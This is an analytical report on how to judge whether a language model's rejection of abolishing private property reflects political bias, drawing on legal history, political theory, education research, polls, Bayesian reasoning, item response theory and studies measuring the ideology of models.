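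The United States proposed repeating Article 17, arguing that anything more precise would bring out the differences between political systems. Egypt, India and Lebanon wanted to add that national law governs the right and that states may expropriate property for public purposes, with whatever compensation the law prescribes. Chile wanted to protect only the private property a person needs for a decent life. A sub-committee then produced a single text, and the Commission voted on it piece by piece.

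The sentence recognising everyone's right to own property passed by 17 votes to none, with one abstention. The United States also wanted the limits on the right to be "reasonable" and compensation to be "just", but it lost both votes by 7 to 6. Supporters of "reasonable" thought that states needed an international standard, while opponents feared that other countries would use one to interfere in their affairs. The Commission then rejected the whole text, also by 7 to 6, and postponed the matter indefinitely. Both covenants of 1966 left the right out.

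An assessor can therefore cite near-unanimous agreement on a general right to own property, even during the Cold War. But that agreement lasted only while nobody specified what the right covered or when a government could override it. The model's "no" is about as general as the sentence that passed 17 to 0, which may be part of why it seems neutral.

National constitutions show where the remaining disagreement lies. Those of China, Cuba and North Korea are a good test because all three countries call themselves socialist.

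The preamble to China's constitution still lists the "socialist transformation" of private ownership of the means of production among the country's achievements. A 1988 amendment permitted a private sector as a "complement" to the public economy, according to China Daily's *Constitution of the People’s Republic of China* (2015). The current text, in the Constitute Project's *China (People’s Republic of) 1982 (rev. 2018)* (2018), calls the private sector a major component of the "socialist market economy" but keeps public ownership dominant. It describes lawful private property as "inviolable" and public property as "sacred and inviolable". The state owns all urban land, and collectives own most rural land, including the plots under people's houses.

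Cuba's constitution lists private and personal ownership separately. In the Constitute Project's *Cuba 2019* (2019), personal property means belongings that are not means of production. Private owners, Cuban or foreign, may hold specific means of production "with a complementary role in the economy". Iacometti's *Il diritto di proprietà in Cuba* describes this role as subordinate. Homes are hard to classify in Cuban law, as they are in the model's question. According to Horizonte Cubano's *The Constitutional Regulation of Private Property in Cuba*, the law treats a home as partly personal and partly private property, with no clear rule for when each applies.

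North Korea goes furthest in restricting private property. Under the constitution in North Korea Leadership Watch's *DPRK Constitution 2026* (2026), only the state and cooperatives own the means of production, except in joint ventures with foreign companies. But the state protects personal property, including legally earned income, and guarantees the right to inherit it. Country Studies' *The Constitution* describes the same distinction in an earlier North Korean constitution.

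All three states protect personal property, at least on paper. If the question covers clothes and furniture, the model's "no" agrees even with the North Korean government. If it covers factories, the "no" contradicts North Korean law but not Chinese or Cuban law. If it covers land, the "no" also conflicts with much of Chinese law. Constitutions are poor evidence of what citizens think, particularly in one-party states, but they show that the consensus behind the "no" depends on which kind of property the question covers.

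### Why critics call a consensus a position

Even if the assessor considers only a country with a solid consensus, a critic can object that people who share the consensus take one arrangement for granted and place the burden of proof on its opponents.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed this objection in *Lochner's Legacy* (1987). In the Lochner case of 1905, the US Supreme Court struck down a New York law that limited bakers to 60 hours of work a week. Sunstein argued that the Court misunderstood neutrality. The judges treated the existing distribution of property and bargaining power as natural, so they saw a law that helped the bakers as a departure from neutrality. But judges and legislators had made the rules of property and contract that produced this distribution, so leaving those rules in place was also a choice.

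The word "illegal" in the property question can lead to the same mistake. It suggests that private property exists without the law and that the law would have to intervene to stop it. In the example of Jennifer's steel factory, the law already intervenes, because the police remove the employees at public expense. Keeping private property legal means continuing this enforcement.

Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel applied a similar argument to taxes in *The Myth of Ownership* (2002). People tend to think of their pre-tax salary as their own money, from which the government takes a share. Murphy and Nagel replied that nobody could earn that salary without courts, a currency, company law and police, all of which taxes pay for. An employee who earns $60,000 and pays $15,000 in tax would not have had the $60,000 without a government. They concluded that we have to judge the whole system of property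 and taxation, by whether it is just and what it achieves, rather than judge a tax by how far it departs from pre-tax income.

This argument is strong against anyone who calls private property neutral because it involves no government action, but much weaker against answering "no". Every alternative to private property also depends on law, and a person can accept everything Murphy and Nagel wrote about taxes and still think that a system with private property works best. A follower of Locke would also reject their starting point, since Locke thought that people could own things before government existed.

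Antonio Gramsci was an Italian communist who wrote his *Prison Notebooks* in fascist prisons between 1929 and 1935. He argued that a ruling class governs by consent as well as by force. Its outlook spreads through schools, churches and newspapers until other people treat it as common sense, even where it is against their interests. Gramsci called this kind of leadership hegemony. He described common sense as a jumble of ideas from different periods, with some good sense in it. On this view, the invented answer's claim that ownership encourages people to work is political because it sounds too obvious to need an argument.

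The hegemony argument is hard to test because almost any evidence seems to fit it. Its proponents can say that people who support private property have absorbed the ruling ideas and that people who reject it have seen through them. One way to check is to look at places where the authorities taught something else. Vietnam's ruling party is communist, yet half of the Vietnamese respondents in the World Values Survey wanted more private ownership of business and a quarter wanted more government ownership. This is some evidence against the idea that people support private ownership only because their rulers taught them to, but it isn't decisive, because Vietnam's government has promoted private business since the 1980s.

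Journalists, like models, have to decide when to be balanced. In *The "Uncensored War"* (1986), a study of American reporting on Vietnam, the media scholar Daniel Hallin divided topics into three spheres according to how journalists treat them. In the sphere of legitimate controversy, which covers disputes between the main parties, reporters give both sides and keep their own views out. In the sphere of consensus, they feel free to celebrate shared values and see no need for an opposing view. In the sphere of deviance, they ignore or condemn people whose views the mainstream considers unworthy of a hearing.

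The invented answer fits this description well. It dismisses abolition, which belongs to the sphere of deviance in most market economies, and celebrates private property as a reporter might celebrate free elections. The same model would probably set out both sides if asked about inheritance tax.

Hallin describes what reporters do, not what they should do, and his findings give a reason to be wary of copying them. Coverage of the Vietnam War became more critical largely as politicians in Washington began to disagree about it. The boundary between consensus and controversy depended much more on whether powerful people were arguing than on whether the war was going well. If models learn where that boundary lies from news reports, they will treat a question as settled for as long as politicians do.

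Much of the support for the objection comes from past agreements. For most of recorded history, legal systems in many parts of the world allowed slavery, and few writers whose work survives from before the eighteenth century called for abolishing it everywhere. An assessor in ancient Athens who used consensus as a baseline would have classed a defence of slavery as neutral. Slavery was also a form of private property. When Britain abolished it in most of its colonies in the 1830s, Parliament paid the owners £20 million in compensation and paid nothing to the people they had enslaved. This is an extreme case of what Sunstein criticised, since Parliament used the owners' existing entitlements as the baseline for measuring loss.

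Agreement about who may own property has changed too. Utrecht University notes that women in many countries could not own any until relatively recently.

These examples prove that a consensus can be badly wrong, but not that the consensus on private property is wrong. The agreement on slavery looked complete only because nobody asked the slaves, so an assessor who relies on a consensus should check whether it includes the people who do worst under the arrangement. For private property, that would mean asking tenants and workers who own little.

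### What the objections leave standing

An assessor can accept all these objections and still conclude that the "no" isn't partisan. If every main party opposes abolishing private property, a model that also opposes it favours none of them, even if they are all wrong. The Athenian who defended slavery was terribly wrong morally, but nobody could have inferred from his defence which Athenian faction he supported.

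Sunstein, Gramsci and the history of slavery therefore bear on whether the answer shows an ideological commitment, and on whether it is right. The critics have a good case that it does show a commitment, because calling private property the reason for freedom and prosperity means accepting an outlook, however many people share it. Consensus is a reasonable baseline for detecting favouritism between parties, but it works poorly for detecting assumptions the parties share.

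A model could try to avoid such assumptions by presenting both sides of every question, but this can produce absurd answers. Free Systems' *AI’s Political Architecture* describes a case from February 2024 in which a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society. Gemini replied that both were bad and that it was up to each individual to decide. The answer took no side, but it treated a man responsible for the murder of millions as comparable to one who posts jokes online. Google quickly fixed the problem.

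US broadcasters faced a related problem under the Fairness Doctrine, which from 1949 to 1987 required licensed stations to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Free Systems recounts critics' claim that stations avoided such issues so they wouldn't have to give time to everyone with an opinion. Declining to answer the property question might similarly be the safest course for a model under a strict duty of balance. Free Systems also points out, much as Fisher and colleagues do, that neutrality favours the status quo. Critics can therefore raise Sunstein's complaint against a model that presents both sides as well as against one that repeats the consensus.

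The Gemini case shows that not every question should get a balanced answer, but it doesn't show which ones should. Deciding whether individuals should own factories involves a difficult trade-off between values, unlike comparing Hitler with a man who posts memes, so an answer that set out the arguments on both sides wouldn't be absurd. But if the question covers people's clothes, a balanced answer would suggest a real debate about a proposal that even North Korea's constitution rejects.

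### How teachers decide which questions are open

Teachers have to decide whether to teach a question as open or as settled. Teaching it as open means helping pupils weigh the answers without steering them to one.

The British philosopher Michael Hand argued for an *epistemic* criterion in *What Should We Teach as Controversial?* (2008). Under this criterion, a teacher should treat a question as open if people can reasonably hold opposing views on it, given the available evidence and arguments. Otherwise the teacher should teach the right answer. Disagreement alone is not enough to make a question open, because some people will deny almost anything, and a school that treated every question they dispute as open would fail to teach pupils to follow evidence.

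Under Hand's test, the quality of the reasons for rejecting abolition matters, not the number of people who reject it. The case for some kind of secure personal possession is very strong. In *A Theory of Moral Education* (2018), Hand defended a rule against stealing with an argument much like Hume's for stable possession. A teacher could therefore treat "Should people be allowed to own their clothes?" as settled. Neither argument settles who should own factories. Cohen's argument that property restricts freedom is at least reasonable, even if one ends up rejecting it. So that question is probably open, and so is whether private property makes societies freer.

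The weakness of Hand's criterion is that somebody has to judge what is reasonable, and people who apply it sincerely can reach different results. A libertarian might consider socialism contrary to reason because of the famines that followed forced collectivisation in the Soviet Union and China. A socialist could reply that those governments were dictatorships and that democratic ownership would work differently.

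In *The Political Classroom* (2015), Diana Hess, an American education researcher, and Paula McAvoy distinguish open questions from settled ones. For policy questions, they look at whether the question has traction in public life, with signs such as ballots, court cases, party platforms, bills in a legislature and political movements. For factual questions, they look at the evidence. Hess had earlier described questions as "tipping" from one category to the other. For example, whether women should vote was once an open question in the United States and is now settled.

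By Hess's test, whether to abolish all private property is a settled question in the United States, because no major party proposes it and no state puts it on the ballot. Narrower questions about property can be open. In 2021, most voters in a Berlin referendum backed a non-binding proposal to take the flats of large housing companies into public ownership, with compensation. A teacher in Berlin using the test would have to treat the ownership of those flats as an open question, while a teacher in Texas might not.

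The two tests give the same result for personal belongings but can give different ones for factories. In a country with no sizeable socialist movement, public ownership of all industry is a settled question under Hess's test, but it stays open under Hand's as long as the arguments for it are reasonable. Hess's test is easier to apply because an assessor can check ballots and party platforms. But it has the same problem that Hallin found in journalism, which is that an idea counts as settled because politicians ignore it. Hand's test avoids this problem but relies on the judgement of whoever applies it.

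Developers could use either test to decide when a model should answer directly. Applied to the invented answer, both tests would allow a plain "no" about belongings, but Hand's would require more caution about land and businesses. Neither test gives much support to the unqualified claim about freedom.

### Whose consensus a model repeats

Developers in Beijing and San Francisco may consider different things obvious. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) looked for such differences in 19 models from eight countries, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Grok from the United States, Qwen and DeepSeek from China, and YandexGPT from Russia.

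The researchers asked each model to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, such as Edward Snowden, in whichever of the six official UN languages it supported. They then showed the model its own description in a new conversation and asked how the writer probably felt about the person, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". They avoided asking for opinions directly because answers to such questions often change with the wording. The request for a description is close to what an ordinary user might type, so it is unlikely to prompt a guarded answer.

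Buyl and colleagues also gave each person tags for the causes they supported or opposed, using 61 tags adapted from a scheme for analysing party manifestos. They converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged them for each tag. To compare regions, they subtracted the average for that tag across all regions and then each region's general tendency to rate people highly. For example, suppose Russian models gave supporters of nationalisation an average of 0.60 when the average across regions was 0.52. The difference is 0.08, but if Russian models also rated everybody 0.03 higher than average, only 0.05 would remain as a sign of particular warmth towards nationalisers. (These numbers are invented.)

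The models differed by region and by language. Western models were relatively favourable to people tagged for human rights, equality and minority groups, and relatively critical of those tagged for nationalisation and Marxism. Russian models were relatively favourable to people tagged for nationalisation and Marxism. Prompts in Arabic produced relatively favourable descriptions of free-market advocates. In a statistical summary of all the ratings, a single dimension, running from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, accounted for 54.7% of the variation. A second, which contrasted criticism of China with support for free markets and a world of several great powers, accounted for 11.3%.

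Buyl and colleagues found the sharpest contrast between American models answering in English and Chinese models answering in Chinese. The people the American models rated much more highly were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while those the Chinese models rated much more highly were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

Models from the same country also differed. Gemini was more favourable to people who supported progressive causes, and Grok to those who supported national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. So even "the American consensus" may be too broad a description of what an American model repeats.

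The study is good evidence that models differ in ways that match where their developers work, but weaker evidence about why. Buyl and colleagues didn't try to identify the causes, because most developers publish too little about how they build their models. Regional differences remained alongside differences by prompt language, which suggests that developers' choices matter too, but those choices include both which texts to train on and how to adjust the model afterwards. Each model also rated its own descriptions, so unusual standards for what counts as praise could distort a model's scores. Americans were over-represented among the people described, and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

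The journal *npj Artificial Intelligence* has since published the study. Tijl De Bie, the senior researcher, told Dolan (2026), in an interview for *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved". That claim goes further than the results, which show only that the models don't share a single standpoint. His proposal for regulators is more persuasive. He compared models to newspapers, which nobody expects to be free of values, and suggested that governments protect variety and prevent monopolies instead of enforcing a particular kind of neutrality.

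The ratings of nationalisers and Marxists are the closest evidence on the property question, and they weakly suggest that praise for private property is more typical of Western models. But a low rating for a Marxist leader may reflect political killings or a failed war rather than a view about who should own factories. An assessor would have to ask models from several countries the property question itself, in several languages, to find out whose consensus the invented answer repeats. If Chinese and Russian models also praised private property, it would be harder to attribute the answer to an American outlook. Even then, developers in different countries train on many of the same texts, so their models could agree with one another more than the countries' populations do.

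## How much one answer can reveal

An answer is evidence of a lean only if models with that lean give it more often than models without it. Almost everyone on the left and the right would reject a ban on private property, so a model's "no" reveals little about whether it leans left or right. The answer reveals more about whether the model supports a market economy, because people who oppose one are much less likely to say no. Probability theory offers a way to quantify both claims.

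### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule specifies how far new evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds. Suppose an assessor wants to know whether a model leans left (L) or right (R), and E is the model's answer. Then

P(L|E) / P(R|E) = (P(L) / P(R)) × (P(E|L) / P(E|R)).

The vertical bar means "given", so P(E|L) is the probability of the answer if the model leans left. P(L) / P(R) is the prior odds, meaning the assessor's odds before seeing the answer. P(E|L) / P(E|R) is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the answer if the model leans left divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. A ratio of 4 turns even odds into four to one, or a probability of 80%.

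Suppose, using invented figures, that 92% of left-leaning answerers and 98% of right-leaning ones reject a ban on private property, and that the assessor initially considers the two leans equally likely. If the model's answer is no, the likelihood ratio is 0.92 / 0.98, or about 0.94, and the probability that the model leans left falls from 50% to about 48%. If the answer is yes, the ratio is 0.08 / 0.02, or 4, and the probability rises to 80%.

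A "yes" would be good evidence of a lean, but the assessor will rarely see one. If half of all answerers lean each way, only 5% say yes, and an assessor who relies on this question will learn almost nothing from the other 95%. The question may still be worth including in a long test, to catch the rare model that says private property should be illegal.

Asking the same model again doesn't help much, because its answers aren't independent. The 92% is the share of left-leaning answerers who reject a ban, and most of them would reject it every time. Once the assessor knows that the model reliably says no, the assessor learns nothing more about its lean from further repetitions. Raising the ratio to the 100th power after 100 "no"s would give about 0.002, which would wrongly suggest that the model almost certainly leans right.

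### Socialists and supporters of a market economy

The same "no" is much better evidence if the assessor is comparing socialism with support for a market economy. Suppose 30% of socialists reject a ban, perhaps because they would leave small businesses in private hands, and 98% of people who support a market economy reject it (these figures are also invented). The likelihood ratio is then 0.98 / 0.30, or about 3.3, in favour of supporting a market economy, which raises a 50% prior on that hypothesis to about 77%.

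The main parties agree about abolishing private property, but socialists and supporters of a market economy often disagree with each other about it. A model's answer can therefore reveal much about its broader ideological commitment even though it reveals little about which party it favors.

How much the assessor learns still depends on the prior. An assessor who was already 95% sure that a commercial model would support a market economy moves only to about 98%. The result also depends on what "private property" covers. If it covers only clothes and furniture, perhaps 95% of socialists would reject a ban, and an assessor who started at 50% would move only to 51%.

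Bayes' rule also compares only the hypotheses the assessor puts into it. The "no" counts against socialism, but it doesn't distinguish a model committed to a market economy from one that repeats whatever most people think. Both would reject a ban nearly every time, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1. An assessor who tested only "socialist" against "supporter of a market economy" could easily miss this and report an ideological commitment that the answer doesn't establish.

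### Praise as a second piece of evidence

The invented answer at the start of the report also praises private property. Suppose that, among respondents who reject a ban, 40% of left-leaning ones and 80% of right-leaning ones praise private property without qualification. Unqualified praise would then have a likelihood ratio of two to one in favour of a right lean.

The assessor can multiply this ratio by the ratio for the verdict, because the 40% and 80% are shares of the people who said no. The combined ratio is (0.98 × 0.80) / (0.92 × 0.40), or about 2.1, which raises a 50% prior on "right" to 68%. Nearly all of that increase comes from the praise.

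A bare "no" is also evidence. On the same figures, 60% of left-leaning rejecters and 20% of right-leaning ones don't offer unqualified praise, a ratio of three to one in favour of a left lean. Combined with the verdict, this raises the probability of a left lean from 50% to 74%. The absence of praise would therefore be stronger evidence than its presence, but only if the model was free to write more than a yes or a no.

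An even prior may also be unrealistic here, because Chen and colleagues found that most of the models they tested were centre-left. A "no" with unqualified praise for private property is evidence that a model leans right, but an assessor who starts out 80% confident that it leans left would still be about 65% confident after that answer.

Praise for private property is stronger evidence of support for a market economy when the alternative is socialism. If, among people who reject a ban, 60% of market supporters and 10% of socialists praise private property without qualification, such praise is six times as likely from a market supporter. Together, the praise and the rejection of a ban put the odds at about 20 to 1 in favor of market support over socialism.

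### What American polls show about abolition

No pollster seems to have asked Americans whether private property should be illegal and published the answers by party. The closest polls come from the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation, an anti-communist organisation. Its *U.S. Attitudes Toward Socialism, Communism, and Collectivism* (2020) reports a survey of 2,100 people aged 16 and over that it commissioned from YouGov. In that survey, 7% thought society would be better off if the government abolished private property and held it for the good of all, 77% disagreed and 16% didn't know. When the proposal was for the public to own all property and the government to manage it, 11% agreed and 69% disagreed.

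A year earlier, YouGov had asked whether all private property should be abolished, without mentioning who would hold it afterwards. In the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation's *US Attitudes Toward Socialism, Communism, and Collectivism* (2019), 11% said yes, 73% said no and 16% didn't know. The foundation later reported that support among millennials had fallen from 22% in 2019 to 10% in 2020. But the 2020 question put the government in charge of the property, and 17% of millennials accepted the version with public ownership, so the new wording may explain much of the fall.

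Neither report splits these answers by party, but their figures allow a rough ceiling on what a "no" could reveal. In 2020, about 8% of the people who gave an opinion on government-held property favoured abolition. Suppose Democrats were a third of the people who gave an opinion, and every supporter of abolition was a Democrat. Then 25% of Democrats favoured abolition, while the other 75% and every Republican opposed it. A "no" would then favour "Republican" over "Democrat" by only four to three, which would raise the probability of "Republican" from an even 50% to 57%. With the 2019 wording, the ceiling is 62%. The true figure is probably well below both, since some supporters of abolition must be independents or Republicans.

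Answers differed greatly by age. In 2019, 22% of millennials wanted to abolish private property, compared with 3% of baby boomers. An assessor who sees that a poll question divides opinion therefore shouldn't assume that the division is partisan.

### What they show about capitalism and socialism

Pollsters ask about capitalism and socialism much more often. In the latest Gallup poll, 55% of Americans viewed capitalism positively and 43% viewed socialism positively, as Rothschild (2026) reported in *Americans' embrace of socialism reaches record high*. This was the first time socialism's positive rating had passed 40%, but Saad (2026) noted in *Socialism's Positive Rating Tops 40% for First Time* that free enterprise was still far more popular.

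Democrats now view socialism more favourably than capitalism. In a CBS News poll from August 2026, 58% of them viewed socialism positively and 32% viewed capitalism positively, according to the Washington Examiner's *Socialism in practice means more power for the Trump administration, experts say* (2026). Yet two-thirds of all the Americans in that poll thought the free market was good for the economy, according to WKMG ClickOrlando's *Poll* (2026). In a Fox News survey earlier that year, 55% of Democrats favoured moving away from capitalism towards socialism, while 78% of Republicans thought the move would be bad. At most 45% of Democrats can have thought it bad, so Republicans were at least 1.7 times as likely as Democrats to give that answer.

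Three other polls include comparable figures for both parties. *Democratic Socialist Policy Ideas Resonate Only With A Minority Of U.S. Voters* (2026), from the conservative opinion site Issues & Insights, reports the views of 1,473 Americans on proposals from the Democratic Socialists of America. Napolitan News Service (2025) surveyed 1,000 registered voters about the free market. Gallup's *Image of Capitalism Slips to 54% in U.S.* gives the party figures from its August 2025 poll. The table converts their figures into likelihood ratios, with the most recent poll first.

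| Poll | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Likelihood ratio | An even prior moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues & Insights, mid-2026 | Against government ownership of the largest corporations | 47% | 54% | 1.15 for Republican | 53% Republican |
| Issues & Insights, mid-2026 | Against abolishing prisons | 61% | 62% | 1.02 for Republican | 50% Republican |
| Napolitan News Service, December 2025 | Favourable to a free market economy | 61% | 70% | 1.15 for Republican | 53% Republican |
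| Gallup, August 2025 | Positive about capitalism | 42% | 74% | 1.8 for Republican | 64% Republican |
| Gallup, August 2025 | Positive about socialism | 66% | 14% | 4.7 for Democrat | 83% Democrat |

The question about government ownership is closest to the property question, and a "no" to it barely distinguishes the parties. The small difference in the table may be due to chance, because the margin of error was 2.8 percentage points for the whole sample and larger for each party.

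The polls on capitalism and free markets are a rough guide to how much praise might reveal. Praise for "capitalism" would be nearly as informative about party as the invented ratio of two to one, while praise for a "free market economy" would reveal hardly anything. Gallup found that wording also matters across the whole population, 81% of which liked "free enterprise" while only 54% liked "capitalism". The invented answer uses none of these terms, but its language about owning things, working and investing is probably closer to "free enterprise", so its praise may be weaker evidence of a partisan lean than the invented figures suggest.

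Questions about socialism separate the parties best, but liking socialism is a poor guide to what someone thinks about property. In the 2020 poll for the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation, 46% of respondents chose a definition of socialism that included a free market and private property, while only 32% chose the one in which the government owns everything. Democrats and Republicans also use the word differently. YouGov (2026) found that 47% of Democrats but only 18% of Republicans counted public libraries as an example of socialism. A Democrat who likes socialism may be thinking of libraries, which would explain why 66% of Democrats viewed it positively in one poll while only 37% backed government ownership of the largest corporations in another.

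The prison figures are a reason to be cautious about polls on extreme proposals. It is hard to believe that 28% of Republicans want to abolish jails and prisons, slightly more than the 27% of Democrats who agreed. Some respondents probably misread the proposal or clicked without reading it. Such answers matter little when opinion is evenly divided, but they can outnumber the sincere answers when few people hold a view. Suppose 4% of people on each side answer at random, so that about 2% on each side say yes by accident. If a poll then found the 8% and 2% in the first example, the 2% on the right would all be accidental. A sincere "yes" would then be far stronger evidence of a left lean than the measured four-to-one ratio suggests.

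### How well a question separates respondents

Item response theory is a branch of statistics that jointly estimates where respondents stand on a scale and how well each question separates them. Psychologists use it to find which exam questions distinguish strong pupils from weak ones, and it works the same way for political opinions.

A common version is the two-parameter logistic model. It gives the probability P that a respondent at position θ answers yes:

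P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

For the property question, higher values of θ mean further left, with the average respondent at 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The parameter b is the position at which a respondent is equally likely to say yes or no. The parameter a (discrimination) measures how steeply the probability of a yes rises around b. If a is large, most people slightly to the left of b say yes and most people slightly to the right say no. If a is zero, everyone has the same probability of saying yes, so the answer reveals nothing about a respondent's position.

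The amount that an answer reveals about θ is called its information:

I = a²P(1 − P).

The formula compares signal with noise. The signal is the rate at which P changes with θ, aP(1 − P), and the noise is the variance of a single yes-or-no answer, P(1 − P). Squaring the signal and dividing by the noise gives the information in one answer, a²P(1 − P). If the answers are independent once θ is fixed, the information from different questions adds up, and the standard error of the estimated position is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total.

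A question that splits respondents evenly provides information of a² × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25a². If only 3% say yes, the information is a² × 0.03 × 0.97, or about 0.029a². If a is the same for both questions, an assessor would need nearly nine of the lopsided kind to learn as much as from one that splits respondents evenly.

The difference is large over a whole test. With 20 evenly split questions and a = 1.5, the standard error is about 0.3 of a standard deviation, which is small enough to tell a moderate left-winger from a moderate right-winger. With 20 questions to which only 3% say yes, it is about 0.9, and the two would be hard to tell apart. Questions don't have to be perfectly balanced, because one with a 30% minority still provides 84% of the maximum information. A test that uses only questions with minorities of at least 30% therefore loses little information per question.

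The model is also consistent with the Bayesian example. When 8% of the left and 2% of the right say yes, the odds of a "yes" are about 4.3 times as high on the left. If a question separated the same two groups with the same a but was midway between them, 67% of the left and 33% of the right would say yes. Either answer would move an even prior to 67% for one side. A "no" to the property question moves that prior by less than two percentage points.

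All of this applies to respondents near the centre, because the information in an answer depends on P, which varies with the respondent's position. If a = 1.5 and someone at the average position has a 3% chance of saying yes, b is about 2.3. The property question is therefore most informative about people 2.3 standard deviations to the left of average, who are equally likely to say yes or no. It would separate moderate socialists from communists well, but Democrats from Republicans poorly.

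Assuming that a is equal across questions may also overstate how much extreme questions reveal. If many of the rare "yes" answers are careless, a will be lower for those questions, and halving a cuts the information to a quarter. Democrats and Republicans rejected the Issues & Insights question on prisons at almost the same rate, so its a is close to zero if the scale runs from one party to the other.

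### Applying the theory to language models

In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) used item response theory to measure the political lean of language models. They wrote 105 statements on economic and social issues in the United States, such as taxation, welfare, gun rights and immigration, and had eight experts and peers review them. They asked six models how much they agreed with each statement, and collected 105 answers per statement from each model.

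Two of the models were the ordinary versions of ChatGPT 3.5 and a small Llama model. The researchers made the other four by fine-tuning these two, which means training them further on selected text. They made an American liberal and an American conservative version of each, which gave them known left and right positions to measure the ordinary models against.

The models could answer in their own words, without the forced choice of most political quizzes. A model made by Mistral then sorted each answer into strong agreement, agreement, disagreement, strong disagreement or a refusal to take a side.

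Wachter and colleagues first used the two-parameter model to estimate how likely a language model was to refuse each statement. (Their printed formula has a minus sign in the denominator where the standard one has a plus.) For the answers that took a side, they then used an extension of the two-parameter model for ordered categories, because the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" may be larger for some statements than for others.

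The ordinary ChatGPT model refused to take a side 92.6% of the time, and the ordinary Llama model 55.0%. The fine-tuned versions refused much less: 0.4% for the liberal ChatGPT, 1.7% for the conservative ChatGPT, 3.5% for the liberal Llama and 12.6% for the conservative Llama. The statement that best separated models that refused from those that took sides was that government should prioritise opportunities for economic growth over economic equality. Large shares of the main parties disagree on this statement, and it is not an extreme proposal. When the ordinary models did take a side, they fell between their liberal and conservative versions.

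Wachter and colleagues concluded from this that ordinary models are less ideological than earlier studies had reported. The refusal rates support part of that conclusion. If a model would refuse 93% of statements when free to do so, a quiz that forces it to answer all of them mostly measures answers users wouldn't see. But ChatGPT's lean score is then based on about 7% of its answers, which may not be typical of the rest. Falling between two deliberately slanted versions is also a weak test of balance. Almost any ordinary model would pass it, especially since the researchers instructed the slanted versions to reflect values such as social justice or limited government while answering.

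The small number of models is a bigger problem. Each statement had 630 answers, but they came from only six models, four of which had been fine-tuned to take sides. As with the 100 "no"s to the property question, repeated answers from one model don't count as separate respondents. The estimates of how well each statement separates left from right may therefore describe these fine-tuned models more than models in general. Wachter and colleagues call their work a pilot study and acknowledge that the results depend heavily on the fine-tuned models. The other two models are old or very small by current standards.

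Measuring refusals separately would still be useful for the property question. If a model refuses to take a side on most disputed statements but answers "no" to abolishing private property, the contrast suggests that it treats the question as settled. The same "no" doesn't suggest this if the model takes sides on nearly everything, and an assessor can tell the two cases apart only by asking other questions too.

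### Why figures for people may not fit models

The likelihood ratios above use percentages for people, but an assessor needs percentages for models. A poll of Democrats doesn't measure how often left-leaning models reject a ban on private property.

Models could easily differ from people. Developers train models to avoid extreme positions, so left-leaning and right-leaning models may both reject a ban almost every time. A "no" would then reveal even less about party than it does for people. This also weakens the more promising result about broader commitments. Suppose training teaches models that otherwise favour socialist policies to reject any radical proposal, so that 90% of them reject a ban instead of the 30% assumed for socialists. The likelihood ratio drops from 3.3 to 1.1, and a "no" raises an even prior on support for a market economy to only 52%, instead of 77%.

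Praise for private property can also be weak evidence of a lean. People who answer a survey tick a box, whereas a model usually writes a paragraph and gives reasons. If a model adds a few warm sentences about almost any institution it discusses, its praise for private property reveals more about its style than its politics. Praise that is twice as common among people with one lean as among people with the other might be almost equally common among models with either lean.

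A model's opinions may also fit together differently from a voter's. A voter's view on taxes helps predict their view on immigration, partly because parties bundle the two. A model learns from text by people in every party and then goes through further training, so it may combine views that few voters hold together. In the Dutch results from Chen and colleagues, for example, the models voted with left-wing parties but had cultural scores far from those of the progressive parties. A scale built from voters' answers could describe such a model poorly.

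In item response theory, the general problem is called differential item functioning, where two respondents at the same position on the scale have different chances of giving an answer because they belong to different groups. A maths question about baseball might be harder for pupils who have never seen a game than for others who are equally good at maths. Statisticians can test for this when they have many respondents from each group. Wachter and colleagues suggest using the same method to compare families of models.

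Polls also let people say they don't know, as 16% did when YouGov asked about abolishing private property. Unless it refuses, a model almost always gives an answer, and a refusal doesn't mean the same as not knowing. Leaving out the "don't knows" can change how much more likely one group is than another to give a particular answer. In the 2019 poll, baby boomers were about 1.5 times as likely as millennials to say "no", but only 1.3 times as likely among people who gave an opinion.

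An assessor could replace the invented percentages in the examples with measured ones by testing several dozen models from different developers. The assessor would use a set of questions on live disputes to determine which way each model leans, then count how often the models on each side reject a ban and how often they praise private property. Finding enough independent models would be difficult because developers often build new models from existing ones. A sample of thirty models descended from the same three would be closer to three independent respondents than to thirty.

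## What happened when an audit counted extreme questions

In June 2026 the Washington Post published a test of political bias in six language models. Some of the questions were about issues on which large shares of the main American parties take opposite sides. Others were extreme, such as whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory. The Post scored both kinds the same way, which affected how far left the models appeared to lean.

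Kevin Schaul, the Post reporter who wrote up the test, used questions from a study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, which put 30 political questions to 24 models. The study's topics included the death penalty, school vouchers, transgender rights and birthright citizenship, according to Harrison (2025) in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*.

The Post required each model to answer in 30 words and turned personalisation off. A reporter then recorded whether each answer included a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both (Schorr 2026, *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*). The table gives Schorr's figures, with model versions from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The last column subtracts the right-only share from the left-only share.

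| Model | Left only | Right only | Both sides | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% | 77 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% | 63 points |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% | 47 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% | 43 points |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 33% | 27% | 7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% | 7 points |

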